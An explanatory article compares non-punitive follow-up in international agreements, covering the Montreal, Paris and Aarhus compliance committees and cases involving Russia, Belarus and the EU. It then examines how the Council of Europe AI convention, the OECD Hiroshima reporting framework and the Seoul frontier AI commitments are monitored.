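# Follow-up without penalties in international AI agreements: the Council of Europe convention, the Hiroshima reports and the Seoul commitments

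## What does it mean to follow up on an agreement without punishing anyone?

International agreements commit governments, and sometimes companies, to actions such as cutting emissions, passing a law or publishing a report. Follow-up means checking whether they did what they agreed to do. Some agreements penalize participants that fall short. Under many others, participants report on their own progress, experts or fellow participants review the reports, and those that have fallen behind get advice or practical help.

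Three international instruments on artificial intelligence (AI) follow up on commitments without punishing participants that fall short: the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the reporting framework that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Environmental treaties have used similar methods since 1990, and most of the vocabulary comes from those treaties.

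### Judgments, penalties and help

Ruritania, an imaginary country, has joined a treaty under which every member submits a report each year. This year it did not submit one.

Another member could take Ruritania to an international court, if one has jurisdiction. If the court ruled that Ruritania broke the treaty, Ruritania might owe reparation to the states it harmed, under the general law of state responsibility. Foster (2024) explains in *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* why such lawsuits rarely help with shared problems. Courts mostly hear disputes between two states, often after the damage is done, and rule only on the points those states raise. The state that sues must also show that it has the right to do so. Governments are slow to go to court, and a missing report seldom harms any one state enough to justify a lawsuit.

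A sanction is a disadvantage that the other members impose on Ruritania because it did not do what it agreed to do. Malgosia Fitzmaurice, writing in the same volume as Foster, gives the suspension of a member's rights under the treaty as an example from environmental law. A judgment need not lead to a sanction, since a court can declare a breach and order nothing further. A meeting of members can also suspend a state's rights without any judge having looked at the case.

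Facilitative follow-up means checking how participants carry out their commitments and helping them correct any shortfalls, without penalizing them. For example, a reviewer might ask a country's environment ministry what went wrong and learn that the only official who compiled the figures had left. The response might then be training, money or a plan with deadlines. Much of the theory comes from *The New Sovereignty*, a 1995 book by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In a passage that Foster quotes, the book describes apparent failures as "problems to be solved, rather than wrongs to be punished". The approach makes most sense where states lack the capacity to comply. Whether it also works on states that are unwilling to comply has long been disputed.

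A finding is a formal statement by a review body that a participant has or has not done what it undertook to do, and it falls between help and penalty. The committee under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change can issue findings of fact, such as that a country never submitted a required report. A finding is weaker than a court's judgment because the committee records what happened and does not order reparation. Yet Foster counts the power as "a partial sanction", which makes sense because a government that cares about its standing will dislike such a statement. A system without penalties can therefore still embarrass governments, and the line between facilitative and punitive follow-up is less clear than the terms suggest.

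### Where pledge-and-review came from

Under pledge-and-review, each participant sets its own commitments and then reports on them for others to examine. The idea entered climate diplomacy in June 1991, when negotiators met in Geneva to draft what became the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Japan submitted an informal paper on it. An archive record of the UNFCCC's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991) describes Japan's paper as offering a possible mechanism for implementing commitments under the convention.

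Japan's proposal was a compromise between the United States, which was refusing emission targets, and most other industrialised countries, which wanted binding targets with timetables. According to books quoted on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays in *June 23, 1991* (2025), Japan wanted states to sign a convention without any commitments at the Rio Earth Summit the following year. They would pledge whatever targets they could, then meet at agreed intervals to review both the pledges and what they had done about them. By August there had been a workshop on the idea at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, and Grubb and Steen's report of it appears in All Our Yesterdays' *August 2, 1991- Pledge and Review* (2024).

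The official record of the Geneva session, the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1991), shows that delegations were far apart on commitments. Several wanted specific commitments in the treaty, while others preferred a flexible system in which countries adopted their own strategies. One delegation objected that pledge-and-review would do nothing to bring developed and developing countries closer together unless its proponents linked it to commitments. Delegations disagreed less about how to conduct reviews. The co-chairs of the working group on mechanisms reported, as a common theme, that "some form of non-adversarial review mechanism" would probably be appropriate.

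The 1992 convention took something from each camp. Bodansky and Diringer (2014), in *Evolution of the International Climate Effort*, read its Article 4.1 as a version of pledge-and-review, because it requires all members to develop national climate policies and report on them but leaves the content to each. Despite its flexibility, that article is legally binding. Article 4.2 set a common but non-binding aim for developed countries, a return to 1990 emission levels by 2000.

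Governments soon decided that this was too weak. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries negotiated, binding emission targets, with consequences for missing them. Participation then shrank. By Bodansky and Diringer's figures, the states that accepted first-round Kyoto targets produced about a quarter of global emissions, and those that accepted second-round targets only 14 percent. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and the Cancún Agreements of 2010 returned to non-binding pledges that each country chose for itself. More than 90 countries, including every major economy, made quantified pledges, but these were hard to compare and together fell well short of what limiting warming to 2°C required. Pledge-and-review has faced this trade-off between breadth and rigour ever since. All Our Yesterdays takes the harshest view, that the approach was always going to fail and that people knew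 this in 1991.

A compliance committee is a standing treaty body that examines individual members' difficulties in meeting their obligations and recommends or decides a response. Pledge-and-review determines who writes the commitments, while a committee is one way of dealing with a member that has trouble keeping them, so a treaty can have either without the other. Kyoto had a committee but no self-chosen targets. Countries' reports on their Copenhagen and Cancún pledges went through expert and peer review, but there was no committee to take up a missed pledge. The Paris Agreement has both. Countries choose their own targets, and a committee follows up on their duties to communicate and report. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on disease outbreaks, had neither when Foster wrote about them. They fixed the capacities that every state must build, and states scored themselves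 on a questionnaire that no one critically reviewed.

### The three AI instruments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states, drew up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It can bind only its Parties, meaning the states (and the European Union) for which it is in force, and it affects companies only through what those Parties do domestically. A signatory that has not ratified is not yet a Party. By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.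 According to Eunews, the treaty enters into force three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The European Union's ratification counts as one of the five, but three member states must still ratify because the Union is not one itself. The treaty therefore binds no one yet. Once it is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of all Parties, will also serve as the follow-up body.

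In 2023 the governments of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote the Hiroshima code, which lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor what the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* calls "voluntary adoption" of the code. In response, the OECD launched a public questionnaire in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round. The organisations that answer are mainly companies, and neither the code nor the questionnaire is legally binding on them.

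The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies made the commitments at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. The commitments centre on safety frameworks. Each company writes and publishes its own, explaining how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do when those risks reach set levels. The arrangement therefore has at least the pledge part of pledge-and-review. The commitments are voluntary. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory ones, and the ministry answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

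### Five questions to ask of any follow-up system

A treaty among states and a set of corporate promises are hard to compare, but five questions make it easier: what is the standard, who reports, who reviews, what is the trigger, and what response can follow? These questions overlap with the headings lawyers use for environmental treaties. Handl's *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* covers how a review starts, who sits on the committee, what powers it has and how open its proceedings are.

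Ruritania's case is simple on the first point, because anyone can check whether it has sent a report every year. If Ruritania had promised "appropriate measures" against pollution, somebody would have to judge what is appropriate, and Ruritania would certainly dispute the judgment. This is one reason why review bodies tend to focus on paperwork. The Paris committee can open a case on its own only for failures that are clear from the public record, such as a missing report. But a system can become good at collecting reports without anyone learning much from them. Foster notes that more states were filing their annual reports under the health regulations, while critics complained that the reports did not assess how well individual countries had performed.

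It matters who reports, because nearly everyone reports on themselves, and people rate their own work generously. The health regulations provide a rare measurement of this bias. Under a voluntary scheme, outside experts visit a country and work with local experts to assess its readiness for an outbreak. Foster cites an estimate that states' scores for themselves are about 20 percent higher than the scores from these visits. The true gap may be larger, because the visiting experts start from the state's own assessment and the state has a say in choosing them.

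If a country submits a report, it might go to independent experts, to other governments, to a secretariat that only files it, or onto a public website. Review by other governments carries political weight, but they may hold back because their own records are open to criticism too. In the United Nations' periodic review of human rights, states question one another every four and a half years, and the state under review decides which recommendations to accept and which only to note. Experts can examine the details more closely, but they depend on governments to act on their findings.

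The trigger is the event or request that opens an examination of one participant's conduct. Ruritania might refer itself to get help, or the missed deadline might open a case automatically. A neighbour might also complain, if the rules allow it, though many governments dislike that option. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* records an objection from the negotiations over one such mechanism that bringing up other parties' performance would not fit its consultative, non-confrontational character. Some rules also require the consent of the state concerned. Without a trigger, members can discuss reporting in general for years and never examine Ruritania's conduct.

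The last step is the response, which for Ruritania might be a letter, a conversation, technical help, a request for an action plan or a public finding. All of these qualify as facilitative follow-up, though a public finding fits slightly less well. Suspending Ruritania's rights or cutting off its funding would not qualify.

### Binding and non-punitive

The word "non-punitive" describes only the response to a missed obligation, not whether the obligation is legally binding. Suppose a treaty in force requires Ruritania to report every year, and the treaty's committee can only offer help when a report is missing. If Ruritania doesn't report, it has still broken international law. If the report were voluntary, missing it would disappoint people but breach no legal obligation, even if the committee responded in the same way. Non-binding rules can also carry penalties, as when a club expels a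 member for ignoring a code that no court would enforce.

The Paris Agreement contains both binding and non-binding commitments. Countries have a legal duty to communicate a target and report on it, but not to hit it. Article 15 requires the committee to work in a way that is "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive". Among the AI instruments, the Framework Convention will bind its Parties once it is in force, while the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments are voluntary. The term "follow-up" covers all three, but "compliance" fits the last two poorly. A United Nations manual, which Vinuales (2010) quotes as the traditional and narrower usage, defines compliance as a Party's fulfilment of its obligations under an international agreement, and a company that answers a voluntary questionnaire has no such obligations.

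Binding duties also make it harder for a committee to help. If Ruritania asks for assistance because it cannot produce its report, it may be admitting to a breach that another state could use in court. Martti Koskenniemi, who was at Finland's foreign ministry when governments negotiated the ozone treaty, thought that procedures of this kind could replace the general law of state responsibility, which would remove the problem. Most later scholars have not followed him, and Foster concludes that the general law still appears to apply. She suggests that governments could agree in advance that a committee's findings will not prejudge any later court case, which would let a state ask for help with less legal risk.

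## How do environmental compliance committees work?

The ozone treaty that Koskenniemi had in mind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its committee is the oldest of its kind, and negotiators of later treaties borrowed from it. Later committees include those of the Paris Agreement and the Aarhus Convention, a mainly European treaty on the public's environmental rights. All three committees are considered facilitative, but they differ considerably in who sits on them, who can bring a case and how strong the response can be.

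### The Montreal Protocol

Each Party to the Protocol must cut its production and consumption of the listed chemicals to set levels by set dates, and report its figures every year. Checking compliance is therefore mostly a matter of comparing those figures with the limits. Governments adopted an interim compliance procedure in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/5*, which they revised in 1998.

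The revised text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), provides for an Implementation Committee of ten Parties. The Meeting of the Parties, where all members decide together, elects them for two years and spreads the seats across regions. Each elected government picks its own representative, so the committee is made up of officials rather than independent experts. A government can serve two terms in a row and must then sit out for a year. The seats appear to matter to governments, since the Ozone Secretariat lists a decision to hold an extraordinary meeting in 2026 on the committee's membership.

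Suppose Ruritania's use of a refrigerant is above its limit. Another Party can write to the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, with evidence. The secretariat sends Ruritania a copy within two weeks, Ruritania has three months to reply, and the file should reach the committee within six months. The secretariat may also ask Ruritania to explain if it notices the excess itself while preparing its report on the data. If Ruritania doesn't answer within three months, or if letters and diplomatic contacts don't settle the matter, the secretariat informs the committee and the Meeting of the Parties. Ruritania can also report itself, explaining why it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". The secretariat's route is the least awkward politically, because no government has to accuse another and the secretariat already reads every Party's figures.

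The committee then tries to establish what happened and why. It can ask for more information, but it can visit Ruritania only if Ruritania invites it. It also exchanges information with the managers of the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to switch to other chemicals and so can finance a solution. Ruritania may attend the discussion of its case but takes no part in drafting the recommendation. The same rule applies to a committee member whose own conduct is at issue.

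The committee only makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which chooses from a short list of possible measures in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*. The first is assistance, including help with collecting data, training, technology and money. The second is issuing cautions, and the third is suspending specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, including those that concern trade, production and access to funding. Suspension is a sanction, even though the procedure as a whole aims at an "amicable solution". Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10*, the Parties have also said that the committee should respond to repeat offenders by recommending steps that protect the integrity of the treaty while taking into account any progress they have made and any help they have received.

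Most of the work is more routine. In 2025 Armenia asked to revise the consumption figures for 2020 to 2022 that serve as its baseline for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. The committee thanked Armenia for its information but found it insufficient. The Ozone Secretariat records this in a public list of recommendations that names the countries concerned. A higher baseline would make later cuts easier to meet, so checking such requests helps keep the treaty's figures reliable as well as helping the country.

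### Russia misses the deadline

Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best known of the ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1 January 1996, with small exceptions. In May 1995 Russia and several other countries in the region warned the other Parties that they might miss the deadline. Their economies had shrunk after the end of communism, and Russia, a large producer, wanted more time.

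The Implementation Committee treated Russia's statement as a self-referral, although Russia had not formally reported itself under the compliance procedure. This opened a case before the deadline had passed. Committee members questioned Russian officials about production, exports and plans for closing the factories, and found the information incomplete.

The Meeting of the Parties took up the case in Vienna in December 1995 and adopted decision VII/18, which named Russia, over Russia's objection. The Parties recorded that Russia was likely to be in non-compliance in 1996 and backed international funding for the phase-out, provided that Russia supplied better data and kept to its plans. They also limited Russia's exports of the chemicals, largely to other former Soviet states.

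The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, then paid for factories and other users to switch to substitutes, and donor governments helped pay, through a World Bank programme, to close down production. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late, and returned to compliance soon afterwards. Besides the funding, Russia received a public finding of non-compliance and a restriction on trade. The decision did not formally suspend any of its rights under the list of measures, though the trade restriction may have had much the same effect on Russian exporters.

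Later decisions on individual countries came to follow a standard formula with the same mixture. The Parties record the breach, note the country's plan with its yearly limits, and promise to treat it like a Party in good standing while it keeps to the plan. They also warn that if it does not, they may consider measures such as cutting off its supply of the chemicals.

### The Paris Agreement's cycle of pledges and reports

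The Paris committee has no limits of this kind to apply, since countries set their own targets. Countries must, however, submit documents on a set timetable, and the committee's role makes sense only as part of that timetable.

Every five years, each Party to the Paris Agreement submits a new target and its plans for meeting it, together called a nationally determined contribution. Every two years, it submits a transparency report on its greenhouse gas emissions and its progress towards the target. Developed countries must also report the money, technology and training they have provided to other countries. The least developed countries and small island states may submit these reports when they choose.

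Technical experts then check each report against the agreed reporting rules and recommend improvements. They are supposed to be "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty", in the words of EnviroNews Nigeria, so they do not judge whether a target is ambitious enough. Other governments next ask questions, first in writing and then in a meeting. C2ES (2026), an American climate policy think tank, describes this stage as non-punitive by design but mandatory for every country.

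In the global stocktake, also held every five years, governments assess how far the world as a whole has come towards the Agreement's goals, without examining any one country. Each Party's next pledge has to take account of the outcome. The first stocktake ended in December 2023, so the pledges due in February 2025 were the first that had to take account of one. The second was due to start at the November 2026 climate conference, COP31, according to ecbi (2026), an initiative that supports climate negotiators from developing countries.

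The later stages have lagged behind the first. By 17 November 2026, countries had submitted 140 first transparency reports and experts had completed 112 reviews, but only 80 Parties had been questioned by other governments. These counts come from the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a proposed closing decision for COP31. Governments failed to agree on that decision, as the UN's climate chief Stiell acknowledged in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), but this does not affect the counts. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026, before many countries have finished the first.

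### The Paris committee

Article 15 of the Agreement created a committee of twelve members, each with an alternate. Two come from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. Governments nominate and elect them, but they serve as individual experts and do not represent their countries.

The detailed rules date from 2018, when governments adopted them as decision 20/CMA.1. The committee must open a case when a Party has not

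- communicated or maintained a pledge,
- submitted a mandatory transparency report,
- taken part in the questioning by other governments, or
- in the case of a developed country, sent its two-yearly outlook on climate finance.

When a party fails to submit a document or misses a session, the committee must open a case and needs nobody's permission to do so. The case may address only that failure, not the content of a pledge or a report.

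If expert reviews find "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a country's reports and the reporting rules, the committee can look more closely at the content of those reports, but only with that country's consent. A Party can also bring its own difficulties to the committee, but other governments and members of the public cannot file complaints about it.

Once a case is open, the committee can talk with the Party, put it in touch with sources of money, technology and training, make recommendations, or suggest an action plan and help to write it. In cases about missing documents or missed sessions, it can also issue findings of fact. The rules bar it from imposing penalties or sanctions and from acting as an enforcement or dispute settlement body. Unlike Montreal's list of measures, its list does not include suspending a Party's rights.

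### 208 cases in one year

The committee faced a major test in 2025, when the deadlines for new pledges and first transparency reports had just passed. At its April meeting it found that 171 of the 195 Parties had not communicated a new pledge and that 37 had not submitted one or more mandatory reports, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). It opened a case for each. It let off six countries that had submitted pledges late but before the meeting ended, and 11 that had done the same with reports.

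That made 208 cases, as the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) confirms. A country that owed both documents counts as two cases. C2ES misreported the figure as 208 Parties, which is more than the Agreement has.

The annual report and two later UNFCCC meeting reports, *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), together cover fifteen months of the cases.

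| End of meeting | Parties without a new pledge | Parties missing a mandatory report | Parties that had not replied to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 171 | 37 | cases just opened |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 | 33 | no total given |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | 28 | more than 45 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 15 | 28 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 14 | 12 |

By 18 November 2026, 167 Parties had communicated new pledges, which leaves fewer than 30 without one.

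Christine Adam, director of the UN climate secretariat's legal division, told the committee in March that its efforts had helped to resolve 50 cases in 2025. That may be right, but these figures are not enough to confirm it, because many governments were simply late and would have published a pledge without any letter. The steepest fall, of 75 cases, came between October 2025 and March 2026. The climate conference in Belém, held during that period, gave governments another reason to have a pledge ready.

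Countries did at least respond to the letters with explanations. They told the committee that money had arrived late or not at all, that they lacked emissions data or people who could model emissions, that control of ministries had changed, or that approval at home took a long time. Some cited armed conflict. The committee could not extend the deadlines, so it urged them to submit as soon as possible. In the autumn of 2025 it held consultations with four Parties. Representatives of bodies that provide finance, technology or training joined if the Party wished. The consultations took place online because the committee had no money for meetings in person. By March one of the four had communicated its pledge. The committee has also had a guide to available help compiled, which seems sensible given how many countries had the same problems.

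Countries that did not answer have been harder to deal with. In March 2026 the committee discussed whether its next report should name Parties that had neither submitted the missing document nor replied to any letter. Members disagreed and postponed the decision. In July, when 12 such Parties remained, they disagreed again. They decided to invite the 12 to a consultation in September and to discuss then whether to name them in the annual report. The public registry already shows which countries have no new pledge, so naming them would reveal little. But it would put the committee's authority behind that information, and some members evidently think this goes too far for a non-punitive body.

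Even the automatic cases involve more judgement than the rules suggest. Members have disagreed about what makes a pledge new. Some think it must run to a later date than the old one, while others would accept a pledge that goes further in some other way. They also disagree about which countries count as developed and therefore must submit the finance outlook. Some go by how a country classifies itself in its transparency report, others by a list annexed to the 1992 climate convention.

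The committee has barely begun work on cases that need consent. By July 2026 it had 43 final expert reviews to consider but no agreed criteria for calling an inconsistency significant or persistent. Until it has those criteria, it can pursue a country that sends no report more easily than one that repeatedly sends poor reports. Governments have asked the committee to review its own rules and make recommendations by November 2027, which would be a chance to change this.

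### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. Because governments have little reason to complain about how a neighbour treats its own residents, the Convention's members let residents complain themselves.

The Parties to the Aarhus Convention set up its compliance committee at their first meeting, in Lucca in 2002. The decision appears in *Review of Compliance* (2004), published by UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, which hosts the Convention. It gave the committee eight members, and the Parties later added a ninth. Members serve in a personal capacity, no two may be nationals of the same state, and each solemnly declares that they will be impartial. Governments and environmental organisations can both nominate candidates, but only governments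 vote. The Montreal Protocol's committee, by contrast, consists of governments, which may themselves be reviewed next.

As under the Montreal Protocol, a Party can complain about another Party or report itself, and the secretariat can refer a Party to the committee. One or more members of the public can also send the committee a "communication" about any Party's compliance. They cannot do so during a new Party's first year, and the Party can opt out of such communications for up to four more years. The Bern Convention on wildlife similarly accepts complaints from the public.

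The committee must consider a communication unless it is anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the Convention. It should take account of whether the person could have gone to a national court, but it can still accept communications from people who have not. The government then has up to five months to respond, and the committee may hold a hearing. Both sides can take part in the discussion and comment on the draft findings, but neither helps to write them. People who fear persecution can ask the committee to keep their names secret, even from their own government.

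This process is much like a court case, except that the committee reports its findings to the Meeting of the Parties, where governments decide what to do about them. In the meantime, the committee can give advice after consulting the government concerned. With that government's agreement, the committee can also make recommendations and ask for a compliance strategy with a timetable. Only the Meeting can declare a Party non-compliant, issue a caution or suspend its special rights and privileges.

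Ireland shows how a case usually goes. It came under the committee's jurisdiction in December 2013, and the committee accepted nine cases against it for consideration, all brought by the public. According to the Government of Ireland's *Consultation on the draft Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (ACCC) Plan of Action*, the Meeting of the Parties endorsed findings against Ireland in three of these cases in October 2021. Ireland then drew up a plan of action and asked the public to comment on it. Nobody threatened Ireland with penalties, but its government had to explain publicly how it would put things right.

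### Belarus and the European Union in 2021

The same October 2021 meeting dealt with a much worse case, in Belarus. The committee had followed the persecution and harassment of environmental activists there since 2014 and had tried to help the country correct it, according to UN News' *Belarus*. In August 2021 Belarus dissolved the environmental organisation Ecohome, which the committee found was also persecution.

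The draft decision before the Meeting gave Belarus until 1 December to restore Ecohome's registration, according to *Aarhus Convention* by the Belarusian news site Motolko.help. If Belarus missed the deadline, it would lose its special rights and privileges on 1 February 2022. Three days of negotiation produced no compromise that Belarus would accept. The Parties had always decided matters of substance by consensus, but this time they voted. The environmental law group ClientEarth reported that Belarus lost by 37 votes to 4, with one abstention.

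Belarus did not restore Ecohome, and the suspension took effect. It was modest in practice and left all of Belarus's obligations in place. Belarus could no longer sit on the Convention's steering body, chair its other bodies or host its meetings, according to Motolko.help's *Belarus was deprived of rights under the international environmental convention*.

Belarus then withdrew from the Aarhus Convention, which the environmental group Arnika (2025) attributes to the government's disagreement with the suspension. The withdrawal took effect in October 2022, and the European Environmental Bureau (2022) reminded the government that the Convention still bound Belarus until then. Soyuz.by's *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention* reports that the government promised to keep protecting the same rights under national law. That promise is hard to believe, since the government had just dissolved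 Ecohome. The Parties had defended their rules, but after the withdrawal people in Belarus could no longer bring new complaints to the committee.

In 2021, by contrast, the European Union, which is also a Party, blocked the Meeting from endorsing a finding against it, as McGlone describes in a paper on the case. The committee had found that EU law gave the public too little opportunity to challenge decisions on state aid (government support for companies). The other Parties did not outvote the EU, and it is hard to see how they could have, since its member states make up more than half of the Parties.

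The European Commission was nevertheless soon examining how to respond to the finding, and a decision on the EU's compliance was back on the agenda for the November 2025 meeting. Before that meeting, the Council of the EU proposed postponing a decision on Poland, arguing that Parties needed enough time to examine the drafts. An independent committee can follow the evidence, but when governments have to endorse its findings, a large enough bloc can delay them.

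### What "facilitative" leaves room for

All three committees can take up a case without the country asking for help. The Montreal committee can do so when the secretariat notices a problem in a country's figures, the Paris committee must act when a required document is missing, and the Aarhus committee can start from a single resident's letter. Some later steps require the country's consent, such as visiting its territory or, under the Paris Agreement, examining inconsistencies in its reports.

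All three committees can also make findings about a particular country. Under Montreal and Aarhus, the Parties adopt decisions that name the country in the title. They did this for Russia over its objection and for Belarus by a vote. But in 2026, members of the Paris committee could not agree to publish the names of 12 governments that had ignored its letters. So members must be willing to make findings, even when the rules permit them.

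Who sits on each committee depends partly on the obligations it reviews. Officials can compare a tonnage with a limit or check whether a report has arrived. Deciding whether a government gave its citizens a fair say over a power station takes more legal skill and more independence. The Aarhus committee comes closest to reviewing the substance of what governments do, and it has had the most trouble getting powerful members to accept its findings. The Paris committee's measures need no endorsement, but they are so mild that members have less reason to resist them.

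The Montreal Protocol and the Aarhus Convention allow a Party's treaty rights to be suspended, and the Paris Agreement does not. How much the threat of suspension matters depends on what a country would lose. Under the Montreal Protocol, Russia wanted customers for its chemicals and foreign money to convert its factories, so the other Parties had leverage. Under the Aarhus Convention, Belarus stood to lose the chance to chair some meetings, and it chose to leave the convention.

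## What can the Council of Europe convention's Conference of the Parties do?

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has no compliance committee and leaves all follow-up to the full meeting of governments, the Conference of the Parties. Under the Montreal Protocol and the Aarhus Convention, a committee prepares cases before the full meeting acts on them.

The treaty is not yet in force, so the best guides to what the Conference will be able to do are the text of the Framework Convention and the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with it. Only the treaty text is binding. The explanatory report comments on it paragraph by paragraph and carries a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Lawyers can still use the report as a supplementary aid in reading the treaty, as the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention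 on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The difference in status matters because the two documents give conflicting accounts of who can call a meeting.

### Six reasons to meet

Article 23(2) of the convention requires the Parties to "consult periodically" for six purposes:

- to help Parties apply the convention, which includes identifying problems and considering the effects of any Party's reservations or declarations
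- to consider adding to the convention or amending it
- to discuss how to interpret and apply it, and make specific recommendations
- to exchange information on important legal, policy and technological developments
- to help Parties settle disputes amicably, where necessary
- to work with outside groups, including through public hearings where appropriate.

Four of the six items in the treaty's list begin with "facilitating" and the other two with "considering". None mentions examining a Party's conduct or deciding whether it has kept its obligations.

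The strongest tool on the list is the recommendation. According to the explanatory report, recommendations are not legally binding, but they may count as a joint opinion of the Parties, which each government should take into account in good faith. Suppose a private hospital in Ruritania treats publicly insured patients and uses an AI system to decide who gets a bed first. The convention applies in full to private bodies that act on behalf of public authorities, and more loosely to other private bodies. It is unclear which group the hospital belongs to, and Stoyanova expects disputes over what acting "on behalf of" public authorities means. The Conference could recommend an answer. Ruritania would be free to disagree, but it should consider the recommendation seriously and would probably have to explain its position at the next meeting. Stoyanova also expects the Conference's work to help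 people interpret the treaty, so a Ruritanian court might take the recommendation into account.

Nothing in the article prevents the Conference from addressing a recommendation to a single Party. But the explanatory report describes the Conference's role as a "general advisory" one and gives the example of suggesting what a legal term means, so the drafters probably had general questions in mind. The item on declarations comes closer to a review of individual governments, because each declaration belongs to one Party and the others can hardly discuss its effects without discussing what that Party does.

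The Conference also has one power that resembles a sanction. Under Article 23(8), it may restrict the participation of a Party that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles. The same applies to a Party from outside the organisation if the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, breaks off relations with it on similar grounds. Neither case depends on how the Party has carried out the AI convention, so the Conference cannot use this power against a Party merely for neglecting its duties under the treaty.

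### Calling a meeting and writing the rules

The convention sets no fixed interval between meetings. Under Article 23(3), the Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference "whenever necessary" and "in any case" if the Committee of Ministers or more than half of the Parties ask for a meeting. The natural reading is that the Secretary General may call a meeting without a request and must call one if a request comes.

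Paragraph 131 of the explanatory report suggests the opposite. It first describes the Secretary General as convening the Conference as appropriate, but then adds that this can happen "only" at the request of a majority of the Parties or of the Committee of Ministers, which would mean the Secretary General could never act alone. The treaty text should prevail, because it is the binding document and because the words "in any case" would make little sense if every meeting needed a request. The negotiating records might show what the drafters intended, but the Council of Europe keeps them confidential, as Stoyanova learned in April 2025 after asking for them.

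The disagreement could matter in the early years. If the treaty had five Parties and two of them wanted to discuss a problem, the treaty text would let them try to persuade the Secretary General to call a meeting. If paragraph 131 is right, they would need the support of either a third Party or the Committee of Ministers. All 46 member states sit on that committee, including those that have not ratified the convention, so governments not bound by the treaty could help to call its Parties to a meeting.

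The rules of procedure will probably matter more than the convening clause. The Conference must adopt them by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, so it will have to meet during the first year. Consensus means that nobody maintains an objection and there is no formal vote, so any Party can hold up a rule it considers too intrusive. According to the explanatory report, the rules must be drafted to ensure effective follow-up, but the report gives no examples of such rules. The convention has no fallback if the twelve months pass without agreement.

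The European Union aims for 27 votes in the Conference, one for each of its member states, according to a July 2025 draft of its decision to join the convention, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025). Only the EU itself would be a Party, and the European Commission would cast the votes after coordinating with national governments. If the EU does not get the 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states join the convention alongside the EU.

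With five Parties, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes if each of the other four had one, and it could decide any question that needed a simple majority. Smaller Parties may object to this. The rules need consensus, so any one of those Parties could block them, and the EU could block rules that gave it only one vote. Either refusal would delay the rest of the rules, including those on reporting.

The practical arrangements are more settled. Council of Europe staff will support the Conference, and the organisation's ordinary budget covers the member states' share of the costs. A Party that is not a member state, such as Japan if it ratifies, will pay a contribution agreed with the Committee of Ministers. If the Conference wants help from outside experts, it can propose to the same committee how to engage them.

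### What a government has to report

Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and "periodically" after that. The Conference decides the format and process for the reports. Each report must describe what the Party has done under two provisions of Article 3, one mainly about the public sector and the other about private companies.

Article 3(1)(a) requires a Party to apply the convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. Public authorities include bodies at every level, from a town council to a supranational organisation. The article also covers a company that runs a benefits system under a government contract. Because the whole convention applies to these activities, Ruritania would have a lot to report. It might explain how people can challenge a decision an official made with the help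 of AI, how ministries assess risks before using a system, and whether the government has considered banning any uses, as Article 16(4) requires.

A bad report is harder to define. Many articles oblige a Party to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the explanatory report, existing measures may be just as sufficient as new ones. Ruritania could fill its first report with data protection and anti-discrimination laws older than the treaty, and if those laws work well for AI, it would have met its obligations.

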